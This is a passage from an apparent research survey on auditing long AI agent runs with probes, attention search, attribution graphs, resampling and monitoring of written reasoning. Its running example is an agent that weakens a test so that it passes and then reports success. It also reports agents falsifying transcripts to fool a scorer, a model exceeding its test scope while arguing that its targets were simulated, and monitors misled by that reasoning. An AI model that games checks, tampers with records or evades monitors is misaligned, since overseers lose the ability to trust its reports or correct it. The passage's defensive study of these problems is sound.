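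The probe has about 350,000 parameters. It compresses each activation from one layer into 64 numbers and uses them to update a running state. This state resembles the one in a Persistent SAE, except that the fraction of the old state it keeps depends on the current token instead of being fixed for each feature. The probe can therefore retain information from an early clue for a long time and still respond immediately to a new one.

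Alfano and colleagues trained the probe on about a million labeled chunks and tested it on 6,282 other transcripts, with a median length of 19,200 tokens and a maximum of 221,100. They set the alarm threshold so that at most 5% of harmless transcripts in a separate set would trigger it. The probe then detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text. With the limit at 1%, the probe detected 65.0% and Kimi K3 detected 27.7%.

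This comparison somewhat favors the probe, which was trained on a million labels produced by the same process as the test labels. Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt at each chunk. On isolated requests from a public benchmark, Kimi K3 and two other language models did slightly better than the probe when few false alarms were allowed.

The pooling rule affected how well a probe located harm much more than how well it picked out harmful transcripts. The scores in the table measure how well each method ranks harmful cases above harmless ones at false-alarm rates up to 10%. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

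| Method | Ranking chunks | Ranking whole transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that scores each token separately | 0.835 | 0.939 |
| Probe with attention over all tokens so far | 0.786 | 0.930 |
| Probe with a running state | 0.884 | 0.950 |
| Kimi K3 reading the text | 0.781 | 0.910 |

The attention probe ranks chunks worse than a probe with no memory. This is consistent with the dilution on Google's long prompts, because each of the attention probe's scores is an average over everything that came before. A harmful passage may also keep the average high after the agent returns to harmless work.

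The training labels mattered even more. Alfano and colleagues trained pairs of probes that differed only in their labels: one had a label for each chunk, the other a single label for the whole transcript. In one pair, the chunk-trained probe scored 0.900 at ranking requests and the transcript-trained probe scored 0.641. The transcript-trained probe was slightly better at ranking whole transcripts, with 0.958 against 0.947. An auditor who has only run-level labels, such as "this agent cheated", could train a probe that finds the bad runs but is poor at finding the turn where the agent cheated.

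Even the chunk-trained probe often marked the wrong place. In 1,586 (56%) of the 2,828 transcripts with harmful chunks, its first flag fell in the first harmful chunk. The first flag came before that chunk in 279 transcripts and after it in 795, and the probe flagged nothing in the other 168. It also flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in harmful transcripts, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless ones. Some of these chunks may have been mislabeled as harmless, because many of the flagged ones looked harmful when the researchers read them. Still, an auditor should also read the turns around a flagged chunk.

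Long transcripts need not cause many false alarms. The probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions of up to 1.02 million tokens, using a threshold meant to flag 5%. It is much less certain that the probe can still detect harm that far into a transcript. Every method tested got worse at detection as the number of preceding tokens grew, although the content of the chunks also changed. The edit in the billing run comes after about 141,000 tokens, and only 29 transcripts in this comparison had chunks with at least 128,000 tokens before them.

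These probes are meant to detect users who want help with an attack and agents that provide it. An agent that cheats on an honest task may have quite different activations. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) deals more directly with the agent's own conduct, using probes to predict whether an agent is about to leak a secret. One probe reads the activation at the last token of the input, before the agent writes anything. A second, for the open model gpt-oss-20b, scores every token of the agent's private reasoning and keeps the highest score. Either would give an auditor one score for each call to the model. Because the reasoning comes before the public reply, the second probe could also be used to stop a leak before it happens.

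### Setting the alarm for a whole run

False alarms accumulate over a long run even with only one check per turn. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a false-alarm rate of 5% per check becomes 64.2% over twenty independent checks. To keep the risk at 5% for all 600 turns of the billing run, the rate per turn would have to be

$$1 - 0.95^{1/600} \approx 0.0000855,$$

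or about one in 11,700.

Real errors are not independent, so it is safer to set the threshold using whole runs. The auditor takes the highest score from each of a set of clean runs and chooses a threshold that few of these scores exceed. Gao shows that being 95% confident of a false-alarm rate of at most 5% requires at least $\ln 0.05/\ln 0.95$ clean runs, which rounds up to 59. By the same formula, a 1% limit requires 299. Producing that many 400,000-token transcripts would be expensive, and checking them for hidden misconduct would be even more expensive.

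The clean runs must also resemble the ones under audit. Gao tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark where agents encounter malicious instructions in tool-call results. A probe read a 7-billion-parameter agent's activations just after such a result to predict whether the agent would carry out the instruction. Thresholds intended to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave rates between 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases.

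A probe can rank cases well and still be useless as an alarm. In the same experiment, a probe on the average activation had a 92% chance of scoring a randomly chosen harmful attempt above a harmless one. At the threshold for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instruction at least once in ten attempts. A probe on only the last token's activation caught two. Gao had planned on at least 40 such cases, slightly more than the experiment produced, and does not claim that activation probes fail in general. But an auditor cannot tell from a probe's ranking score alone how many real cases it will catch with a manageable number of alarms.

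### Searching the attention pattern

Even if a probe marks turn 212, it cannot show which earlier text the agent was drawing on when it made the edit. The attention patterns contain part of the answer, but one pattern for the billing run takes up 320 gigabytes. Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Stream*, developed a way to find the strongest links without storing the whole pattern. (They put the memory for all the patterns of Gemma 3 4B on a text of 100,000 tokens at 3.84 terabytes. With 34 layers, 8 heads per layer and 20 gigabytes per pattern, it should be 5.44.)

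Stream works with blocks of tokens. Blocks of 32 tokens are roughly sentences and blocks of 128 roughly paragraphs. For each block and each head, it looks for the $k$ blocks that receive the most attention. In the billing run, with blocks of 128 tokens and $k = 8$, the search for a block near the end would go as follows:

1. Divide the 3,125 blocks of the run into eight branches of about 390 blocks.
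2. Cut each branch in half, which gives sixteen halves.
3. Score each half by its first block. The score is the largest product $q_i \cdot k_j$ between a token $i$ in the current block and a token $j$ in that first block.
4. Keep the eight halves with the highest scores and discard the others.
5. Repeat from step 2 until each branch is a single block.

This takes about nine rounds, or 144 comparisons instead of 3,125. The result is at most 25,000 links between blocks for each head, which fit easily into memory. Stream's memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text, and its running time grows only slightly faster.

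Because of the shortcut in step 3, Stream may discard the passage that led to the edit without ever comparing it with the current block. In the first round, each half covers about 25,000 tokens, and Stream scores it by the first 128, so it may miss a passage in the middle. The method relies on nearby blocks having similar scores, which seems less likely in an agent transcript that jumps between code, error messages and reasoning than in ordinary prose.

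Rosser and colleagues run the model with only the selected links and search for the smallest $k$ at which it still produces the same next two tokens, so the auditor does not have to guess $k$. They do not prune the first three layers, because earlier work found that doing so can severely damage the output.

With these settings, Stream removed 97% to 99% of the links in mathematical reasoning texts of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, written by a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The remaining links still showed blocks that attracted unusual attention from later text. These blocks are candidates for "thought anchors", steps that strongly influence the rest of the reasoning. However, the attention heads that showed them most clearly varied with text length.

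In a second test, Gemma 3 1B had to retrieve a fact hidden in a long text. Stream removed 90% to 96% of the links, and the model could still find the fact. Rosser and colleagues present the method as suitable for 100,000 tokens on consumer hardware and even for a million, but the longest text shown had 20,000 tokens, one twentieth the length of the billing run.

The most useful experiment for an auditor used a text of only 1,000 tokens. The model found the hidden fact with $k = 6$ but not with $k = 3$. Rosser and colleagues subtracted the smaller set of links from the larger to isolate those that made the difference. The fact seemed to reach the output by two routes, one through a pair of blocks in the middle of the text and one through the last few blocks. An auditor could use the same comparison to look for the links behind a particular action.

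At some settings, retrieval failed on texts above 8,000 tokens when the fact was near the end. A block late in the text has more earlier blocks to choose from, so a fixed $k$ discards a larger share of them. It is hard to tell how much pruning caused the failures. Rosser and colleagues define the setting $s$ by

$$k = \left\lfloor 1 + \left(\frac{T}{b_q}-1\right)s \right\rfloor ,$$

where $b_q$ is the block size, and write that a larger $s$ means more pruning. In the formula, a larger $s$ gives a larger $k$, which means less.

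Two matching tokens are also a weak criterion for an audit. In the researchers' tests, a model that reproduced two tokens usually went on to reproduce the whole answer, but those answers were short. Suppose the agent's final message in the billing run begins "All tests". The model could probably produce those two words from the last test output alone, so the smallest successful $k$ might leave out every link to turn 212. An auditor would have to apply the search to the edit itself, which requires already knowing where it is.

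Finally, Stream covers only attention and leaves out the computation within each token position. Rosser and colleagues also make no causal claims for the links it keeps. A strong link shows which earlier tokens a head attended to, which may or may not have affected what the agent did.

### Training a model to use fewer links

The alternative is to change the model so that there is less to search. Draye and colleagues give every possible link from token $i$ to token $j$ a gate, which is open with probability $\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)$, where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A closed gate blocks the link completely. Training then reduces the expected number of open gates across all layers, on the condition that the model predicts text about as well as before:

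$$\min_\theta \sum_{\text{layers}}\sum_{i,j}\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{prediction loss}\le\tau .$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\tau$ for the highest loss the researchers accept. The penalty on open gates grows while the loss stays within this limit and shrinks when the loss exceeds it.

Draye and colleagues argue that keeping only the top $k$ links, as Stream does, is a poor way to retrain a model, because imposing the limit all at once breaks the model's performance and gives every token the same number of links, although some need several and many need none. After training with their own method, GPT-2 used only 0.22% of its links, far fewer than one per token in an average head. OLMo-7B, a larger open model, used 0.44%. Prediction loss rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 for OLMo.

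The models' mechanisms also became easier to isolate. When GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters, it took 61 attention heads to account for 90% of its preference for the right letter. The retrained version needed nine, and in most of those, each token attended to the letter to be copied, a fixed distance back. Across a wider set of tasks, explaining the same share of behavior took between 5 and 97 times fewer links in the retrained models.

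A developer would have to train the model this way before deploying the agent. If the billing agent ran on an ordinary model, retraining it afterwards would produce a different model, whose links might not be the ones the agent used. The training also has to work at the length of real runs. Draye and colleagues trained OLMo on sequences of 512 tokens, which is shorter than an average turn in the billing run. If the model still used 0.44% of its links over 400,000 tokens, each head would use about 350 million links.

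## Whether a coarse causal account still describes the computation

An auditor may know that the agent edited the test at turn 212 without knowing why. Der and colleagues propose answering such questions with an attribution graph that has turns in place of tokens. In the billing run, the graph might have a strong edge from an error message at turn 192 to the edit, and the auditor would like to conclude that turn 192 caused the edit.

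A causal graph of turn averages may not describe the model's computation. The model computes with tokens and never calculates the average of a turn, so an edge in the graph connects two quantities that do not occur in the computation. The edge can still be correct, just as heating a sealed container of gas raises its pressure even though no single molecule has a temperature. The dispute is over whether turn averages behave like temperature or combine things that have different effects.

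### When a simpler account is still true

The theory of causal abstraction requires that detailed states sharing a coarse value have the same effects on whatever follows. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, illustrate this with 99 voters and a campaign that can air either or both of two advertisements. If the voters fall into three groups of 33, and the members of each group respond to the advertisements in the same way, then three group totals can replace the 99 votes. The smaller model still correctly predicts the effect of airing an advertisement. They warn against merging variables into their sum if two settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

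Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, apply the theory to neural networks, to tell faithful simplifications from "just-so" stories. Let $L$ be the detailed model, $H$ the simple one, and $\tau$ the rule that turns a detailed state into a simple one. Let $i$ be a change to the details and $\omega(i)$ its counterpart in the simple model. Then $H$ is a true account of $L$ if, for every such change,

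$$\tau(L_i) = H_{\omega(i)} .$$

A coarse causal account can be exactly right. To test one, someone makes a change in the detailed model, runs it and simplifies the result. They then simplify the same change and run the simple model with it. The two results must match. Assembly code can pass this test as an account of a computer's hardware, although it leaves out most of what the individual bits are doing.

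Most simplifications in science are only roughly right, as Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, point out. They therefore measure the largest gap between the two routes,

$$\max_i\; d\big(\tau(L_i),\, H_{\omega(i)}\big) \le \alpha ,$$

where $d$ is a distance and $\alpha$ the error someone is willing to accept. They also define a milder version, which averages the gap over the likely ways of making a coarse change. Their example is setting a room to 70°F. Superheating one corner and freezing the rest could give the right average, but no ordinary heater does this, so it makes sense to ignore the possibility.

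An auditor may not be able to ignore the hot corner. Der and colleagues cite earlier findings that models gather information about a sentence at its full stop and about a name at its last token. The information in a turn may therefore be concentrated in a few tokens instead of spread evenly.

### A cause that averages to zero

Beckers and Halpern also discuss a case in which averaging is safe. Suppose that an earlier turn has $n$ tokens with values $X_j$, and a later turn has $m$ tokens with values $Y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}X_j + V_i$, where $V_i$ stands for all other influences. If $\sum_i a_{ij}$ is the same number $a$ for every earlier token $j$, then

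$$\bar{Y} = \frac{an}{m}\,\bar{X} + \bar{V} .$$

The averages fully describe the earlier turn's effect on the later one if every token in the earlier turn has the same total effect on the later turn. In a transformer this can hold only approximately, because attention gives some tokens far more weight than others.

The simplest failure involves only two tokens. Suppose one unit of a feature at the first token raises a later feature by 3, and one unit at the second token lowers it by 3.

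| Strength at the two tokens | Turn average | Effect on the later feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| 2 and 0 | 1 | 6 − 0 = +6 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 0 − 6 = −6 |

The three cases have different effects but the same average, so a graph built from averages gives each of them an edge of weight zero. In the billing run, the agent might mention a test file twice in one turn, once because the test looks outdated and once because the instructions say to leave tests alone. The first mention could make the agent more likely to make the edit, and the second less likely.

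### Attribution graphs with turns as nodes

Der and colleagues give the edge from feature $A$ in one turn to feature $B$ in the same or a later turn the weight

$$W_{A\to B} = \frac{1}{|T_A|}\sum_{t\in T_A} \alpha_{A,t}\,\big(\hat{d}_A\cdot g_t\big).$$

Here $T_A$ is the set of tokens in the source turn, $\alpha_{A,t}$ is the activation of $A$ at token $t$, and $\hat{d}_A$ is the direction of $A$. The gradient $g_t$ describes how the average input to $B$ over $B$'s turn would respond to a small change in the residual stream at token $t$. The formula therefore estimates $A$'s contribution to $B$ at each token and averages the results.

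With a turn-averaged SAE, $\alpha_{A,t}$ is the same at every token, so the +3 and −3 cancel. Per-token and nested SAEs keep a separate activation for each token, so their edge in the second row of the table would be $\tfrac12(2\times 3 + 0\times(-3)) = 3$. Coarse nodes therefore cause less error if the calculation uses the per-token values before averaging.

Der and colleagues built their graphs from SAEs at four layers of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one test, they gave the model a system prompt of twelve paragraphs, each with its own instruction, and a user query that concerned one of them. For example, the query "What is 347 multiplied by 28?" concerned a paragraph about showing each step of a calculation. They treated each paragraph as a turn and measured its share of the system prompt's influence on the output. For all eight queries, the relevant paragraph's share was larger than it was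 with a neutral query.

The increases were small, between 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points for the turn-averaged SAE. The shares alone would have misled an auditor. With the multiplication query, the paragraph on calculations had about 7.0%, less than the 8.3% from an equal split among the twelve paragraphs. Three of the other relevant paragraphs were also below 8.3%. The paragraph with the assistant's name had 20% even when the query was neutral. So the evidence came from comparing two graphs. For the billing run, an auditor might need a comparable stretch of work in which the agent left the test alone.

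The largest example is a 14-turn conversation in which a user wore a model down from refusal to compliance and then to repetitive nonsense. The full graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges. Der and colleagues kept the nodes responsible for 80% of the influence on the output and the edges responsible for 98%, which left about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. From these they assembled by hand a small diagram that runs from nuclear weapons and AI safety disclaimers in earlier turns, through a feature for jailbreak attempts, to a feature for degenerate text.

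Tracing the per-token features back in the same way led to chemical compound names and JSON, a data format. The turn-level account is much easier to understand, but that does not make it truer, since the chemistry features may be just as much a part of the computation.

### Do the edges predict what happens?

Der and colleagues tested this by taking 300 other conversations, with 2, 4 or 6 turns, and building a graph of each with all three kinds of SAE. For each graph's 40 strongest edges between layers, they added the source feature's direction to every token of its turn and measured the change in the target feature, for a total of 36,000 interventions. The target nearly always moved in the predicted direction, and did so for at least 95% of the edges in every graph. The sizes of the changes also matched the predictions, but less closely. Per-token features were best at ranking the effects,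 while the predictions from nested features were closest to proportional to the measured effects. Turn-averaged features did worse on both.

This is good evidence that a strong edge in a short conversation usually stands for a real effect. It is much weaker evidence about missing edges, because the intervention adds the same amount to every token. In the two-token example, the resulting effects of +3 and −3 would cancel, so the intervention would confirm an edge of zero. The sample also contained only the strongest edges, so it would have left out any that had cancelled. An auditor can therefore trust a finding that turn 192 had an effect more than a finding that no other turn did.

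Agreement also fell as the conversations grew longer. The gradient is a linear approximation of the model's response to a change, and Der and colleagues suggest that more of the nonlinear effects it omits build up between source and target in longer texts. Their longest conversations here had six turns, one hundredth as many as the billing run.

Two other scores measure how much of the computation the features account for. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or the text rather than from error nodes, with influential nodes counting for more. Replacement is the share of paths from the text to the output that avoid error nodes. Nested features scored highest on both, followed by per-token features and then turn-averaged ones.

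Turn-averaged features probably came last because each contributes the same vector at every token, so differences between tokens end up in the error nodes. It is harder to explain why nested features beat per-token features, since nested features reconstruct single tokens slightly less well. Der and colleagues conclude that nested features are better suited to turn-level attribution. A plausible reason is that they are also trained on turn means, so more of what they represent survives the averaging in the edge formula.

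Both scores rose with conversation length even though agreement with interventions fell. One hypothesis from Der and colleagues is that longer conversations spread the computation over more features. Both scores are computed from the edge weights, so an auditor cannot use them to detect when the weights become less accurate. A long run could therefore produce a graph that looks nearly complete but is wrong in many places.

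### From 14 turns to 600

The size of a graph for the billing run is easy to estimate, though nobody seems to have built one. With 128 features per turn at each of four layers, 600 turns would give about 307,000 nodes. The 14-turn graph contains nearly every edge it could have. (There are 105 ways to pair a turn with itself or a later one, 6 ways to pair two layers, and $128^2$ pairs of features for each, which makes 10.3 million.) The number of edges should therefore grow with the square of the number of turns, to about

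$$10.4\text{ million}\times\left(\frac{600}{14}\right)^2 \approx 19\text{ billion}.$$

If pruning removed the same proportions as before, about 55,000 nodes and 200 million edges would remain. Averaging over turns makes the graph far smaller than a token-level graph, but it would still be far too large to read.

The auditor therefore needs another, coarser level. A graph of a dozen phases would have about 6,100 nodes, slightly fewer than the 14-turn graph. But each phase would average over about 33,000 tokens, and errors could grow from one level to the next. Geiger and colleagues note that a chain of exact simplifications is itself exact. Beckers and colleagues show that this guarantee does not hold when the lower level is only approximate, because simplifying it further can multiply the error.

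An auditor could also use a probe or an attention search such as Stream to pick a few dozen turns, then draw the graph for those alone. The graph would be readable, but it would leave out any cause the probe or search missed.

### Changing the text and running the model again

Researchers can avoid averages altogether by changing the text and letting the model continue. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for single sentences. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved ten hard mathematics problems, once correctly and once incorrectly each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. For each sentence $S_i$, the model wrote 100 continuations from just before it and 100 from just after it. The importance of the sentence is

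$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big],$$

where $A$ is the final answer when the sentence stays, and $A'$ the answer when the model writes some other sentence $T_i$ with a different meaning. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero if they are the same.

By this measure, sentences that make a plan or express doubt about earlier work matter most. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and demands an answer, had rated calculations as most important. But a calculation often follows almost automatically from an earlier plan. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model started towards the wrong answer, 20, and its chance of reaching the right one, 19, fell over several sentences. That chance rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert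 the number to decimal first. The older method missed this rise because the decision had not yet produced a result.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) draws the same distinction for agents, between a step's direct effect on a decision and its total effect, which includes the effect of everything the step led the agent to do in between. A step with almost no direct effect can have a large total effect. Suppose the error message at turn 192 makes the billing agent open the test file at turn 205, and what it reads there leads to the edit. An attribution graph of the finished transcript takes the text of turn 205 as given, whether the graph is built from turns or tokens. It therefore leaves out turn 192's effect on the decision to open the file, which may be that turn's most important effect.

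Bogdan and colleagues compared the two kinds of effect. They blocked all attention to one sentence without changing the text, and measured how the model's predictions for later sentences changed. The results correlated with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 solutions, at 0.20 on average and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider these correlations substantial, given that the measures capture different things and resampling is noisy. Even so, an auditor would often pick different sentences depending on the method used.

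Resampling has its own difficulties on an agent run:

- Everything after the changed step happens afresh. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) warns that the outcome may then differ because of chance in later steps, and includes a rule to correct for this.
- The environment has to respond afresh too. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one reply in a finished conversation and replays the user's original messages. An agent's tool results depend on what it did, so an auditor would need a copy of the billing software as it stood at that turn.
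- Two causes can hide each other. If the error message and the instruction to make the tests pass would each have led to the edit, changing either one alone has no effect. Bogdan and colleagues list this among the problems they have not solved.

The compute required is another obstacle. Resampling every sentence of one solution takes up to 30 million tokens. Resampling every turn of the billing run, with 100 continuations to the end each time, would take about 12 billion.

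Reading the transcript for likely causes takes much less computing than replaying the run with changes, but it is not a substitute. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removed single documents from an agent's search results and replayed the search from there. How useful a document looked by itself did not predict how much its removal mattered.

The question also has to be specific. In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that cancels a flight reservation because of a policy and the customer's confirmation, but takes the reservation number from the customer's first request. "What caused this action?" therefore has at least two correct answers. They wrote 1,396 more precise questions and had small open models rank the earlier steps for each one. The rankings used gradients for the choice between the actual action and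 an alternative without the aspect being asked about. With a language model to settle disagreements, the system found the right source in 64.5% of cases, compared with 60.4% for the best large model that read the transcript.

The small models had not taken the actions they were explaining, so their success shows that gradients from a different model can identify the step a careful reader would name. Liu and colleagues therefore make no claim about the acting model's internal computation. Likewise, if a turn-level graph points to a sensible turn, that is weak evidence that the graph describes what the agent computed.

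### Scoring explanations by their predictions

A causal explanation should at least help someone predict what would happen if the cause were different. CHIVE, a system that Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, developed in an Anthropic research program, turns this into a test. It works in four steps:

1. A model answers tens of thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most are ordinary chatbot conversations, and about 9% are agent transcripts.
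2. A second model looks for unexpected behavior in the answers.
3. An agent proposes causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, each time sampling new answers.
4. A judge reviews how well the experiments support the explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, and gave the wrong range of values in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`, the error appeared in one of 30 answers. The original names had apparently misled the model. An investigation like this costs one or two dollars.

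Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether tools that read activations help predict the results. Claude Opus 4.8 received a transcript and a claim that an edit would change the behavior, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. Opus could also call an SAE, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations) up to five times.

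None of the tools improved on reading the transcript alone. This held for both models under study and with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro in place of Opus. The tools sometimes helped, as in the `randomNum` case, where the autoencoder's description included a random integer between min and max. At other times they missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. They usually described both the suspected cause and the behavior without connecting them. The autoencoder's output contained a statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims.

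The edges of an attribution graph are statements of this kind, but Karvonen and colleagues did not test any graphs, so their result isn't evidence against turn-level graphs. It does show that a useful graph would have to outperform a strong model that has only read the transcript. The test also misses small causes. For example, it would count a turn that made cheating ten percentage points more likely as having no effect.

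In a post on the study, Karvonen and colleagues add that most of these behaviors were simple, and that deliberate deception may have clearer internal representations. They still conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive for now. The same seems true of claims based on turn-level graphs, which have passed a test of their strongest edges in short chats but not a test like the one in this study.

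### Where the gradient stops

A later turn can attend to an earlier one until compaction replaces the earlier turn with a summary. The model then reads the summary as new text and no longer uses the old activations, so no gradient leads from a message after the compaction to a turn before it. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (Gou, 2026) distinguishes such text from stored activations that a system has moved to slower memory and can load again. Gou also notes that summaries tend to lose details and conditions.

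The same thing happens between agents. A lead agent sends instructions to a sub-agent, which sends back a report or leaves a file. The two agents may be different models, whose features do not correspond. In the Transect demonstration, both happened many times, so a single attribution graph could cover only a fragment of the run.

An auditor can cross these gaps in stages. Suppose the billing agent had compacted its context at turn 300, and the summary included "updated an outdated rounding test". One graph could link the final message to this phrase, and another could link the phrase to turn 212.

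The auditor can test the link between them by editing the text. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a method that keeps the run fixed up to one decision, changes only the context the model sees at that decision, and compares samples from both versions. The auditor could change the phrase to "weakened the rounding test so that it passes" and check whether the final message still reports success without comment. For sub-agents, *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes C3, which samples other messages one agent might have sent and measures how the outcome changes.

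A compaction makes the auditor's task easier in one respect, because afterwards earlier turns can affect the agent only through the summary, any messages the software kept, and the files and other changes they left behind. If two histories leave all of these the same, they must have the same effects on what follows, apart from chance. Causal abstraction requires exactly this, and here it holds without approximation. But the auditor needs the summary as the model received it. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* treats reading and writing memory as steps in their own right, and points out that the records a provider keeps determine which effects anyone can estimate.

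### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could settle the dispute by running an open model on tasks of several hundred turns, in an environment that saves its state after every turn. They would choose actions such as the edit at turn 212, build a turn-level graph for each, and use it to predict how much every earlier turn mattered to that action. They would then measure a turn's direct effect by rewriting it, leaving the later text unchanged and sampling the action again, and its total effect by restarting the agent from that turn.

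Three details would make the results informative:

- The sample has to include turns with weak edges, since these are where cancelled effects would show up.
- Some turns need several rewrites with nearly the same average features but different wording or order. If these have different effects on the action, turns are too coarse a unit.
- A strong model that has only read the transcript should make the same predictions, as in CHIVE.

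For the billing run, drawing 30 samples for each of the 211 turns before the edit would require generating about 4 million tokens to estimate the direct effects and 450 million to estimate the total effects. Repeating the experiment on runs of 6, 60 and 600 turns would show how quickly the graph loses accuracy as runs get longer.

If the graph beat the transcript reader on total effects, and rewrites with the same average had the same effect, an auditor could fairly say that turn 192 caused the edit. If the graph succeeded only on direct effects, the auditor could make only the weaker claim that the agent drew on turn 192 when it made the edit. If the graph did no better than the transcript reader, it would add nothing to reading the transcript.

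## Whether the written record is enough

Suppose the agent in the billing run explained its edit at turn 212 as an update to an outdated test. A careful reader can see from the transcript that the new test lets wrong prices through. But the transcript may not show whether the agent believed the test was outdated or only wanted the failure to go away, which matters for predicting what it will do next time. Tools that examine the model's internals might show which it was, but they are worth the extra work only if the transcript is misleading often enough and the tools are more reliable.

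### What written reasoning can reveal

Agents often write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can read it during the run. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident, which METR also investigated. OpenAI says the monitor it now uses on written reasoning was not running at the time, but would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI is judging its own monitor in hindsight, but the claim is plausible because the agents discussed the attack in writing on their message board.

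OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* provides more systematic evidence. Monitors that could read the agent's reasoning did better than monitors that saw only its actions, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. A weak monitor watching a strong agent improved with more compute, and improved faster if it could read the reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions also helped. A developer can also choose a smaller model that reasons at greater length, which can match a larger model and be easier to monitor but uses more compute overall.

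Text is also easy to search on a very large scale. After its models got into outside systems during tests, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew of and no others as severe. An earlier, hurried search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the group that contained one of the four, so a text search can miss incidents when it doesn't cover all the transcripts.

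The length of an agent run partly helps the reader. A model can do some thinking without writing anything, but an intention survives a compaction only if the model has written it down or forms it again afterward.

### Where written reasoning falls short

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in July 2025 by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends monitoring models' written reasoning alongside other safety methods, but warns that the opportunity to do so may be fragile. There are now signs of this fragility. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes for Anthropic's interpretability team that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

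Neither finding shows that these models conceal their aims in agent runs, because being able to solve a problem silently is different from hiding something. But the findings do make what a transcript leaves out less informative. A transcript with no mention of cheating would be fairly reassuring if the billing agent ran on a model that needs to write out its plans, but less so if the model could do more of the work internally.

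A model can also write a lot of unsound reasoning. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In the institute's own later investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replicated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other providers' models gave similar results.

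Reasoning of this kind can mislead a monitor. Anthropic used its own four incidents to test new monitors that read written reasoning. They caught three but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor accepted the model's arguments that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Reading the reasoning therefore helps a monitor on average but can make a particular case harder to catch. Anthropic's separate system for blocking actions in real time reliably caught this behavior, so the monitor's failure came partly from accepting the model's explanation.

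Agents may also tamper with the record. Henry notes METR's finding that the agents in the Hugging Face incident researched how to alter or delete their transcripts because they thought a scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications. All were small, but METR could not rule out better ones it had missed. Internal methods offer no protection if the auditor recomputes the activations from a falsified transcript, so the developer would have to save the original activations during the run.

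### How a natural language autoencoder works

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) let researchers compare what a model writes with what it represents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trained NLAs on Anthropic's models, up to Claude Opus 4.6.

An NLA's two models, a verbalizer that describes activations and a reconstructor that recovers them, both start as copies of the model under study. Each round of training goes as follows:

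1. The original model reads a text, and the researchers take the activation $x$ of one token at a middle or late layer.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed request to describe an activation. At one position in the request, $x$ replaces the vector that would normally stand for a word. The verbalizer does not see the text that $x$ came from.
3. The verbalizer writes a description $z$ of four or five short passages.
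4. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that produced $x$, reads $z$ and computes an estimate $R(z)$ of the activation.
5. Training moves the reconstructor's estimate closer to $x$, and rewards the verbalizer more the closer the estimate came.

Both models therefore learn to reduce the same error,

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - R(z)\rVert^2 .$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it generates text one word at a time, and a gradient cannot pass through the word choices.

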